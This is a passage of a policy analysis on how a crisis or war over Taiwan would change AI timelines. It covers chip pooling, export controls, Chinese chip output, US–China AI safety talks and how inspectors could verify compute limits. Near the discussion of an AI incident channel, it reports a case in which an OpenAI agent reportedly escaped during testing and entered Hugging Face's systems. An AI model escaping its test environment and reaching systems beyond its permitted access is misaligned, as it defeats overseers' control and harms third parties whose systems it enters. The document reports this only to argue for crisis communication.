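China's government has broader powers. Under its National Defence Mobilisation Law, in force since 2010, the state can requisition equipment and buildings from companies and individuals once it has declared a mobilisation, but it must pay compensation. It also holds small stakes with special rights in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba, and large companies rarely refuse an official request. Beijing could therefore probably make companies share their chips even before declaring a mobilisation. The shared pool would still be much smaller than an American one, and it would be awkward to use because Chinese developers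 have a mixture of Nvidia and Huawei chips that run on different software.

### The arithmetic of pooling

Merging the chips of several developers would give the combined project more compute at once. How much time this saves depends on how fast compute would otherwise have grown:

months gained = 12 × ln(size of combined project ÷ size of largest developer) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

As in the previous section, we use Epoch AI's growth rate of 2.5-fold a year. If a merger makes the project 2.5 times larger than the biggest developer, the project gains one year of normal growth. If it makes the project four times larger, the gain is ln 4 ÷ ln 2.5 = 1.39 ÷ 0.92 ≈ 1.5 years.

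Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025 show what real mergers might achieve. OpenAI, the largest developer, had computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million H100 chips.

| Who merges | Combined compute (H100 equivalents) | Compared with OpenAI alone | Normal growth gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 3.3 million | 1.9 times | 8 months |
| Those two and Anthropic | 4.5 million | 2.6 times | 12 months |
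| Those three, Meta and SpaceXAI | 6.1 million | 3.5 times | 16 months |
| All chips owned by the five largest cloud companies | About 14 million | 8 times | 27 months |

The last row would require taking the chips that run search engines and social media, as well as those used by nearly every other cloud customer. Some of the 14 million had also not yet been installed. All the figures are uncertain, and Google DeepMind's compute could be from 1 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents.

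Berg and Ho expect a merger to make the project four to five times larger. They count this as about one year of progress because the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. The same increase would equal more than a year of progress if training runs were growing more slowly.

Pooling looks most valuable during a chip shortage. In the previous section's example, losing 90% of new chips for two years delays progress by about 18 months if progress depends on compute alone. A merger that brought progress forward by 16 months would cut that delay to about two months. After a four-year stoppage, the same merger would cut the delay from 27 months to about 11.

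These results are probably too optimistic, because a merger doesn't create any chips. It allows a larger training run and stops companies from repeating each other's experiments. If two companies had been running each useful experiment, ending the repetition would double the number of useful experiments, which is worth about nine months. If the companies had mostly been trying different things, the gain in research would be small. And if one developer was already far ahead of the others by the time of the war, merging would help less.

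Combining different chips would take some work, though probably not years, since Anthropic already rents processors designed by Google, Amazon and Nvidia.

The jump can happen only once, because no large American rivals would be left to absorb. The government could ask allies for their chips, but the United States already has most of the world's AI compute.

### What armed forces would do with the chips

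An army at war might choose to make more use of existing models rather than train better ones. In the American-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, Maven, an AI-enabled system made by the American company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, as The Next Web noted in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026).

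Running models for targeting, intelligence and cyber defence takes chips that researchers could have used. If the armed forces took a fifth of a developer's research compute, that would set it back by about three months of normal growth. During a shortage, the developer could not quickly replace those chips. Military spending might still pay for more research later, but the military's use of chips could easily slow AI development in the first year of a war over Taiwan.

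A government that values AI in war may also restrict it. In June 2026, less than four months after the Iran war began, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to take its two most advanced models offline. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The government took these steps without a new law and while developers were competing hard with China.

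In a war over Taiwan, officials might reasonably keep the best models for the armed forces and a few trusted companies. Research could continue, but developers would lose customers. Anthropic's income was reportedly approaching $45 billion a year in May 2026, more than it was spending on compute. If officials cut off much of that income, the government would have to fund the research that customers had been paying for, as well as replace any money investors had withdrawn.

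## What would happen to export controls and Chinese chip-making

Export controls limit how many AI chips reach China. The United States would almost certainly tighten them in a war over Taiwan, but Chinese companies already buy so few American chips legally that a ban on sales would do them little harm. They would suffer more if they could no longer rent chips abroad or get foreign parts for their own chip factories.

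### The rules in December 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The best chip it now allows China to buy is Nvidia's H200, one generation behind the company's Blackwell chips. American officials have reviewed each export application individually since January 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). They have approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba and ByteDance, and charge a 25% tariff on chips that pass through the United States on their way to China.

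Few H200s have reached mainland China, largely because the Chinese government wants companies to use Chinese chips. In July an American official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Buyers also need a Chinese import licence. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the US is thought to allow each buyer up to 100,000 chips, most of which the buyer must keep outside the mainland. In November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese approval, and Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them to China.

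Congress may soon write stricter export limits into law. The annual defence bill, whose text came out on 8 December, would ban Blackwell sales to China for 18 months and make businesses track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

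China already cannot buy the best chipmaking tools. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an extreme-ultraviolet machine there, and it requires licences for ASML's most capable older machines, which use deep-ultraviolet light. Chinese factories can still buy many other machines, and ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. The MATCH Act, part of the defence bill, would give American allies 150 days to adopt stricter limits. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Reuters that the act was weaker than its first version but would still stop exports of several critical tools. ASML would also need American permission to service restricted machines in China.

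Chinese developers can avoid the limits on chip sales by renting American chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule meant to stop this, which took effect on 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it works with. For an H200:

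989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

With 760 H200s, a training run of 10^26 operations would take more than ten years. A Chinese company could still rent smaller numbers of chips to serve customers or test ideas. Data centres that were already over the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because American officials fear that traders there will pass the chips on to China.

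Taiwan's own law is weaker. Taiwan blacklisted Huawei and SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, in June 2025, but a year later sending AI chips to other Chinese customers without permission was still not a crime, so prosecutors had to charge suspected smugglers with falsifying documents, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026). The economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, has since confirmed that the government will add AI servers and advanced chips to its export control list, though 自由時報's *台灣出手了！龔明鑫證實：AI晶片違規輸中恐負刑責* (2026) notes that he gave no starting date. Smugglers would then face up to five years in prison, a fine of about $92,500, or both, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. DIGITIMES's *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (2026) links the plan to the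 foreign direct product rule, which the United States uses to control goods that other countries make with American technology.

### What a blockade or war would change

The table compares the current rules with two possible outcomes of a conflict.

| | December 2026 | Long blockade or war | Settlement that favours China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | H200 by licence, but Nvidia has stopped shipping | None | H200 sales resume, perhaps with newer chips |
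| Chipmaking tools | No extreme-ultraviolet machines; many older ones allowed | No American machines, parts or repairs, and probably none from allies | Repairs resume, perhaps with better machines |
| Rented chips abroad | Licence needed above about 760 H200s | Little or no access | Easier licences |
| Smuggling | A crime in the United States, not yet in Taiwan | More enforcement and fewer chips, but higher prices | Less reason to smuggle |

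In the first weeks of a war, Chinese developers might gain chips, because their government could release the H200s stored in Hong Kong. China has about 8% of the world's AI compute, a ninth of the American share. By the end of 2026 the world should have the equivalent of about 50 million H100s, of which China would have about four million. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but is equally fast, so another 600,000 would increase Chinese compute by about 15%, or roughly two months of normal growth.

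Smuggled chips would be harder to replace. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Many AI servers come from Taiwan, so a blockade would cut off the smugglers' supply too. They could try to buy used chips from data centres elsewhere, and Chinese buyers would pay a lot for them. Taiwan's planned penalties would matter most in a quarantine, when planes carrying chips could still leave the island.

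Losing rented chips could slow some Chinese developers within months. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses its overseas chips entirely. If each release still brought the same improvement, Moonshot would progress half as fast. The estimate covers only one company, and larger ones such as Alibaba have more chips of their own. Moonshot may also have an interest in making the rule look harmful.

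American officials would find it easier to stop new rentals than existing ones. The main threat to a data centre already over the threshold is being barred from buying controlled chips in future. If a war had stopped most chip production, there would be few new chips to buy anyway, and a Chinese customer might pay well to rent the old ones. But the owner would also need spare parts, software updates and American goodwill, so most owners would probably comply.

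Chinese developers can also use fewer chips by distilling better models. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*. Sources disagree about how much it helps. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an American official saying Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

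Distilling American models would become less useful in a long war, because those models would improve more slowly. American companies would also try harder to block Chinese users, although resellers could hide who the customer was.

### What China might get in a settlement

American governments have often eased export controls in exchange for something else. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market, and allowed them again three months later, as Becher describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. President Trump agreed to H200 sales after a summit with Xi. A government that wanted to end a blockade of Taiwan would have a much stronger reason to make such a deal.

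*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* considers concessions ranging from chips to ASML's technology. These would take effect at different speeds. Nvidia could ship finished chips within weeks, if it had any in stock. ASML could resume repairs within weeks or months, which would help Chinese factories keep up their output. Extreme-ultraviolet machines would take much longer to help. SMIC ordered one in 2018 and never received it, so its engineers have no experience using them in production. Even if ASML delivered machines in 2028, SMIC would probably not make many chips with them before 2030.

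China might therefore ask for chip-making tools first. It has refused most of the H200s it could already buy, and more Nvidia chips would take customers away from Huawei. A severe shortage could change its mind. Congress could also make a deal harder by passing an 18-month ban on Blackwell exports to China, because the president could then offer those chips only if the law allowed exceptions.

### How many AI chips China can make

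SMIC, which makes Huawei's AI processors, has no extreme-ultraviolet machines, so it has to print the finest layers in several passes. This takes longer and creates more flaws. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that close to 40% of Huawei's newest AI chips worked, up from 20% a year before. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick wrote later that year that Chinese chips still lagged in performance and were hard to make in large numbers.

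Estimates of Huawei's output vary widely. Jeffrey Kessler, an American official, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Other estimates were several times higher, partly because Huawei had a stockpile of processors from Taiwan. CSIS reported that TSMC had made more than two million of them for a company that secretly passed them to Huawei. Some of China's supposedly domestic supply of AI chips has therefore depended on Taiwanese factories that a war would stop.

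Memory may limit production more than processors do. The United States banned sales of high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024, and Chinese companies bought large amounts just before the ban. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) that CXMT, China's main maker of this type of memory, could produce about two million stacks in 2026. Huawei's 910C processor uses eight:

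2,000,000 ÷ 8 = 250,000 processors

Once the old stock of memory ran out, Huawei could finish only about 250,000 such processors a year, even if SMIC made more, unless CXMT or Huawei produced more memory.

In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire estimated that the chips Huawei produced in 2025 had 5% of the total computing power of Nvidia's. He forecast that this would fall to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, because Nvidia's chips improve faster and Nvidia sells many more of them. McGuire supports the controls, and his forecast from late 2025 can't include any progress CXMT has made since, but the memory figures support the same conclusion.

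Huawei would have to grow very fast to have a large share by 2030. If its share does fall to 2% in 2027, and Nvidia's output then grows 2.5-fold a year, like the world market now, Huawei would need to grow about 4.3-fold a year for three years to reach 10% in 2030. China's other chip designers could add to the total, but they need the same factories. The rule described by the Council on Foreign Relations would stop Chinese companies from having advanced chips made abroad, which would add Alibaba's and ByteDance's orders to those SMIC already has to fill.

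A Chinese extreme-ultraviolet machine could improve China's chip-making prospects, though probably not before 2030. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced extreme-ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Mass production would take longer.

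A war could raise China's share of AI chip production much faster than advances in Chinese chip-making could. If an invasion in 2027 cut Nvidia's output by 90% and left Huawei's unchanged, the ratio of Huawei's output to Nvidia's would rise from 2% to 20%.

### Whether a cut-off would help Chinese chipmakers later

Some critics of export controls expect them to slow Chinese AI now but strengthen China's chip industry later. The evidence since October 2022 supports the first prediction better than the second.

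The first controls took time to have much effect. Nvidia soon sold China modified chips that met the new limits, and the United States didn't close this gap until a year later. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on such chips. By 2024 the shortage was clearer. The head of Huawei's cloud business said that "nobody will deny" China's computing power was limited, and DeepSeek later delayed a model because it lacked compute, according to Powers-Riggs and Bresnick. In a war the effect would come sooner, because the United States would be unlikely to leave such a gap open.

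In August 2023, less than a year after the controls began, Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor from SMIC, which people often cite when they argue that progress would be faster later. But analysts had found chips from a similar SMIC process in a Bitcoin-mining machine in July 2022, so SMIC had developed much of the technology before the controls. China had also been subsidising its chip industry through a national fund since 2014.

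The controls brought Chinese chipmakers new customers, because AI companies that would have preferred Nvidia had to buy from Huawei. Those sales gave Huawei money and experience. But the Chinese government now also sends customers to Chinese chipmakers when it holds back Nvidia's H200s, and James reports that domestic chips already dominate the Chinese market. A wartime ban on American chips would therefore bring Huawei few customers that it doesn't already have or expect to get.

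Chinese chip factories would lose foreign parts and engineers. They have partly prepared for this, and Chinese buyers accounted for nearly half of ASML's machine sales in the first half of 2024. But the machines need regular repairs, and the most advanced light-sensitive chemicals come mainly from Japan and last only months in storage. A cut-off might barely reduce output in the first month but reduce it substantially by the end of the first year.

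In October 2022 American toolmakers withdrew their staff from Yangtze Memory, a Chinese maker of storage chips. The company had to slow its expansion, but it kept its factory running and later made competitive products using more Chinese tools. That suggests a cut-off would slow Chinese chipmakers without stopping them. SMIC might suffer more, because the processors it makes depend more heavily on ASML's machines and a wartime ban would probably include more countries.

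A cut-off would probably reduce China's chip output for a year or two, then encourage more investment in Chinese chip-making tools. Much of that investment is already under way, so the extra capacity before 2030 would be small.

### Rare earths and other materials

China could respond by withholding materials that foreign factories need. It mines about 70% of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals, and refines about 90%. Chipmakers use small amounts in polishing powders and in coatings that protect the inside of their machines. The motors that position wafers in those machines contain rare-earth magnets.

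In April 2025, after the United States raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. By May its magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year before. Ford closed a Chicago car factory for a week, and some European and Japanese manufacturers also paused production. Exports recovered over the summer after talks between the two governments.

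China announced much broader rules that October. They covered five more metals and foreign goods with traces of Chinese rare earths, and officials would examine uses in advanced chips case by case. Three weeks later, before most of the new rules had taken effect, China agreed to suspend them for a year. In return, the United States suspended a rule that extended its export blacklists to companies owned by those on the lists.

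China's 2025 restrictions on rare earth exports are good evidence that it can quickly hurt foreign manufacturers, but weaker evidence that it could stop chip production. The factories that closed made cars. Chip factories use much smaller amounts of rare earths and can afford almost any price for them. The price of yttrium, which is used to protect chipmaking equipment, rose more than tenfold outside China in 2025, yet AI chip production kept growing.

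A wartime ban would be harder to cope with, because it could last for years and leave no legal way to buy. Existing factories might run on their stocks for months, but toolmakers and builders of new factories would have more trouble, and they would compete for magnets with makers of missiles and drones. A ban would therefore do most harm to the recovery, perhaps delaying new factories in the United States and Japan by several months. The US defence department has invested in MP Materials, an American mining company, but the company's large new magnet factory is not due to open until 2028. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think China's leverage may shrink over time, so a ban would probably do less damage in 2029 than in 2027.

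### When controls would change the date

Controls on chip sales mostly move compute from one country to another. At recent growth rates, the world added the equivalent of about 30 million H100s in 2026, so the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong were about 2% of a year's supply. If an invasion cut that supply by 90%, the same chips would be about 20% of what remained. Officials who decided where they went would have ten times as much influence over each country's share of new compute.

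Export controls on chip-making tools and repairs can also reduce the world's supply of AI chips. In peacetime the effect is small, because China makes so few of them. After an invasion, China's factories could be among the few still running, so any production lost to the controls would be a larger share of the world's supply.

While the United States leads, slowing China probably has little effect on when the first advanced AI arrives, because China would come second anyway. A war could reverse the order. In the earlier example, a war delayed American developers until 2033 and Chinese ones until the middle of 2031. If tighter controls delayed China by another year, the first advanced AI would arrive in mid-2032. A settlement that restored China's access to rented chips and repairs could shorten that extra delay, even if it didn't help American developers.

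## What a crisis would do to cooperation on AI safety

A crisis over Taiwan would probably stop official US–China talks on AI safety for months or years. As of December 2026, the talks have not produced any limits on development, so stopping them now would hardly change when advanced AI arrives. Stopping them later in the decade would matter more if the two countries had agreed to slow down by then, or were close to agreeing.

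### What China suspended in 2022 and 2024

Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in early August 2022. On 5 August China cancelled or suspended eight kinds of talks and cooperation with the United States. The table lists five of them, and the other three covered returning illegal migrants, legal help in criminal cases and cross-border crime.

| What China stopped | When it resumed | Gap |
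|---|---|---|
| Climate talks | November 2022 | 3 months |
| Cooperation against illegal drugs | November 2023 | 15 months |
| Defence policy talks | January 2024 | 17 months |
| Meetings on avoiding military accidents at sea | April 2024 | 20 months |
| Talks between regional military commanders | September 2024 | 25 months |

Taiwan was only one reason for the longer gaps. In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, and China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart the same day. Still, the military talks took the longest to resume, although they would be the most useful in a crisis.

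Some cooperation continued. Three weeks after the suspensions, the two governments signed an agreement that let American inspectors check the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. China had resisted such inspections for years, but without them the companies would have had to leave American stock exchanges. This is encouraging for AI because a serious agreement on AI would also need inspections, and China accepted foreign inspectors during a dispute over Taiwan when refusing would have done it enough harm.

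In July 2024 China suspended talks with the United States on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The two sides had held only one round, and the talks had not resumed when President Joe Biden left office six months later. But contact on AI continued. Chinese and Western scientists met in Venice that September to discuss AI safety, and in November Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A few days later China's defence minister declined to meet his American counterpart. Robertson (2024), in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*, described this as the first breakdown in military talks for a year.

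In these cases, China was reacting to a visit and to arms sales. A blockade or an invasion would probably stop more kinds of talks and for longer.

### AI talks in 2026

US and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) says that meeting stalled, and calls for future delegations to include both senior officials and technical experts. Two years later, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue on AI between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Xi called Taiwan "the most important issue in China-U.S. relations" during the same visit and warned that mishandling it could lead to conflict.

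China's commerce ministry confirmed that China and the US had held their first AI dialogue as part of a round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the American side and proposed on 20 September that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks did not cover export controls on chips.

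At a summit in Washington later that week, Trump and Xi agreed to hold another exchange in November and set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments, except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. The two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026) quotes CNN's verdict that the summit had produced "little substance" on AI.

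Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and keep them under human oversight (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

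Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Officials had been considering joint tests of advanced models, according to a Washington Post report that Scott (2026) describes in *AI Chip Dispute And Expiring Trade Truce Cloud Trump's Shenzhen Summit*. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed on guardrails. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for better communication on AI risks and for AI to remain under human control. It doesn't mention guardrails, joint tests or whether the November exchange took place. It is safest to conclude only that the two leaders agreed to keep talking.

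Taiwan came up at all three summits but did not stop the AI talks. In September Xi wanted the United States to stop selling arms to the island, according to WPLG's *Trump hails ‘truly great friendship’ with China’s Xi Jinping as summit begins* (2026). In Shenzhen he told Trump that the United States should "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan and avoid major setbacks in relations, and Trump replied that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence. Xi also praised cooperation on drugs and on returning migrants, which China had suspended in 2022. China could suspend both again, along with the AI talks.

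So far, chips have caused more friction than Taiwan. The American rule on renting chips abroad took effect the day of the Shenzhen meeting. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts list the new chip curbs among the main threats to improving relations.

Holding the AI dialogue within trade talks might protect it in a small crisis, because China's 2022 list of countermeasures did not include economic talks. In a blockade, though, the United States would probably respond with sanctions, which would make trade part of the conflict.

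The incident channel would be most valuable during such a crisis. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre at a Beijing university, points to a case in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing and got into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an American agent broke into a Chinese network during a blockade, Chinese officials might mistake it for an attack. A quick warning through the channel could prevent that mistake, but only if someone on the Chinese side answered.

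### How large a brake a crisis would remove

Ending the talks would speed up advanced AI only if the talks would otherwise have slowed it, and most current proposals for talks would not slow it. MacCarthy and Schonander want a modest exchange of technical advice. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, favours talks limited to the most extreme risks. It rejects giving China chips in return for safety commitments and considers a broad truce in AI competition unrealistic.

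Other proposals go further. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* argues that the two governments should discuss slowing down AI development. The most detailed plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that thinks AI far beyond human ability could cause human extinction. Under the plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards such AI, potentially for decades. The coalition would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, monitor those above 10^22, and restrict research into better methods. DeepSeek's R1 model took about four times the upper limit to train, so the ban would cover models that companies were already making in 2025.

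A crisis could speed up AI development by making an agreement to slow it less likely. The size of this effect depends on how likely the agreement was before the crisis and how long it would have lasted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance of an agreement that delays advanced AI by five years. That chance adds six months to the expected arrival date. If a crisis cuts the chance to 2%, it adds only about one month, so the crisis brings the expected date forward by about five months. That would cancel almost half of the one-year delay that a two-year chip stoppage might cause.

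A 10% chance looks too high for late 2026. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist yet. But an agreement already in force by 2029 would slow AI development much more, and losing it could speed development up by more than the chip shortage slows it down.

### Pauses that no law requires

A company's own pause is easier to start and to abandon than an international agreement. Anthropic's recent training delay depends on the company's own judgement that it can wait. A war with China would strengthen CEO Dario Amodei's fear that authoritarian states will build powerful AI first, and the US government could pressure the company through military orders.

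A chip shortage would lower the cost of postponing a large training run. Customers would pay more for access to models, so a developer could earn more by using the freed chips to serve them. This kind of pause might last through a war, although developers would be doing it for profit.

The pause in nuclear testing is a useful precedent. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty, and the pause continued after the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane in May 1960. But in 1961 the three countries had a much more serious dispute over Berlin, and the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September, less than three weeks after East Germany began building the Berlin Wall. It had carried out more than 50 tests by the end of the year.

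A quarantine of Taiwan might resemble the spy plane incident, while a long blockade would look more like Berlin. The burst of nuclear tests also shows that a country can quickly make up for lost time if it has kept preparing. An AI developer that continued its research during a pause could do the same, which is another reason to expect that ending a pause would only slightly change when advanced AI arrives.

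### How inspectors would count chips

An agreement to limit AI would need verification, because each country would suspect the other of cheating. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Developers can increasingly spread one training run over many sites, so no single site has to look suspicious. Inspectors could instead watch the narrow supply chain that AI chips come from.

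Inspectors first establish where the chips are by visiting data centres and monitoring chip factories, then use cameras to make sure that no chips leave. Newer chips could report their own location by answering signals from servers in known places. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby, unless someone has extracted its secret key and used it to fake the reply.

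Second, inspectors check what the chips are doing. A data centre could keep records of its work and let inspectors rerun a sample of it. It could also limit the flow of data between groups of chips, so that they could still run models for users but not carry out a large training run. Most of these methods need years of development, though Scher and Thiergart think physical access can often replace the missing technology.

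Scher and colleagues would require monitoring wherever someone gathers more than the equivalent of 16 H100s. At 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s would need about five years for a run of 10^24 operations:

10^24 ÷ (16 × 0.4 × 989 × 10^12 per second) ≈ 158 million seconds ≈ 5 years

About 325 hidden H100s could finish a training run of 10^24 operations in three months. The world has computing power equivalent to about 50 million H100s, so a cheat would need to hide only about one in 150,000. Smugglers probably took far more than 325 into China in 2024 alone. Inspectors would therefore struggle to count every chip even in peacetime. A higher limit would be easier to enforce, since a run of 10^26 operations would need 100 times as many chips to finish in the same time.

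### Whether a war would scatter production or leave less to watch

If an invasion stopped Taiwan's production, new AI chips would at first come from only a handful of plants in the United States, South Korea and China, and inspectors could count the chips fairly easily. But these would matter less than the tens of millions already in use. Governments might move some of the chips already in use to protected military sites and keep foreign inspectors out.

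After an invasion, the location of the remaining chip factories may matter more than their number. In peacetime, most AI processors pass through Taiwan, which neither Washington nor Beijing governs. After an invasion, an AI safety agreement would depend on the United States and China letting each other's inspectors into domestic factories that supplied their armed forces.

Replacing Taiwan's output would mean more chip factories to monitor. Scher and colleagues warn that bottlenecks in the chip supply chain are more likely to loosen the longer an agreement is delayed, and a war would give many governments a reason to loosen them quickly. But new leading-edge factories outside China would still need ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, so inspectors could track the machines and estimate how many chips each factory could make. They couldn't do this in China, where SMIC makes chips without these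 machines. A war would probably make compute harder to verify in China, but only slightly harder to verify elsewhere.

If a war delayed an agreement, better training methods would also make it harder to enforce. Training would become 216 times more efficient in three years if efficiency improved sixfold a year. To hold AI at the same level, negotiators would have to lower the limit on training from 10^24 operations to about 5 × 10^21, which two H100s could reach in three months. At the annual rate of 1.9-fold that Patel and Han measured in small models, a cheat would need about 50 chips. A chip shortage would slow the search for better methods, but even the slower rate would make cheating much easier.

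The plan also relies on interviews and whistleblowers to detect banned research. Those would be very hard to arrange between countries at war.

### What followed the Cuban missile crisis

A frightening crisis can also lead to agreements. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The US government needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of the Soviet leader's messages. The following June the two governments agreed to set up a direct line for communication, and in August 1963 they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water.

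China Daily (2026) quotes a commentator, Teng, who argues from this history that the United States and China can cooperate on AI risks while competing fiercely. Root's finding that shared dangers make cooperation possible supports this in theory.

The 1963 agreements left out whatever was hard to check. Other countries could detect tests in the air from the fallout, but detecting underground tests required inspections. The Americans wanted about seven inspections a year and the Soviets would accept only three, so the treaty let underground testing continue. The two countries did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972, when the Soviet Union had more than three times as many warheads as in 1963. On that timetable, a crisis over Taiwan in 2028 might produce a working incident channel by 2029 and limits on compute around 2038.

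The Cuban missile crisis made American and Soviet leaders afraid of nuclear weapons, which they then restricted. A blockade of Taiwan would make the United States and China more afraid of each other, but not necessarily of AI. It might do both if an AI system caused an accident or nearly started a war during the crisis.

A war that left China and the US with equal compute could remove one obstacle to an agreement. If Salib is right that China won't accept permanent second place, China might be more willing to negotiate as an equal, but the US might then fear ending up second.

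The effect on cooperation would depend heavily on how the crisis ended. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, neither side invaded, and both could present the outcome as a success. When the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote on a new arms treaty. The Senate never approved it, although both countries mostly kept to its limits for several years. A short blockade that ended peacefully is therefore the kind of conflict most likely to help cooperation, and it would also delay the chip supply the least.

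### Whether a delay would give safety researchers more time

If a chip shortage delayed advanced AI by a year, researchers would have another year to learn how to keep it under control. That helps only if they can keep working. The gain, in years of normal safety research, is:

extra safety work = delay − (length of disruption × share of safety work lost)

Suppose that the disruption lasts two years and advanced AI arrives after it ends.

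| Delay to advanced AI | Loss of safety work that cancels the gain | Result if half the safety work is lost |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 25% | 6 months less |
| 12 months | 50% | No change |
| 18 months | 75% | 6 months more |

The shortage would also slow safety research, which needs compute too. If safety work followed Tadepalli's formula and kept its usual staff and share of compute, it would lose about 27% of its progress over the two years. The same formula gave an 11-month delay to advanced AI, so safety researchers would still gain the equivalent of about four months of work. If developers also halved the share of compute they gave to safety, the loss would rise to about 47% and the gain would disappear.

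In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team working on how to control AI far more capable than people. Fortune reported in May 2024, the month OpenAI disbanded the team, that the team had never received that much. Such a promise would be even harder to keep if a Taiwan crisis made chips scarce and customers and the armed forces were competing for them.

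Funding could fall as well. Many of the largest donors to AI safety made their money in technology, and a war would lower the value of technology shares. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 ended a charitable fund that had committed more than $160 million in under a year, some of it to AI safety. Governments might make up part of the loss, since armed forces want reliable systems, but they would probably pay for work on their own weapons first.

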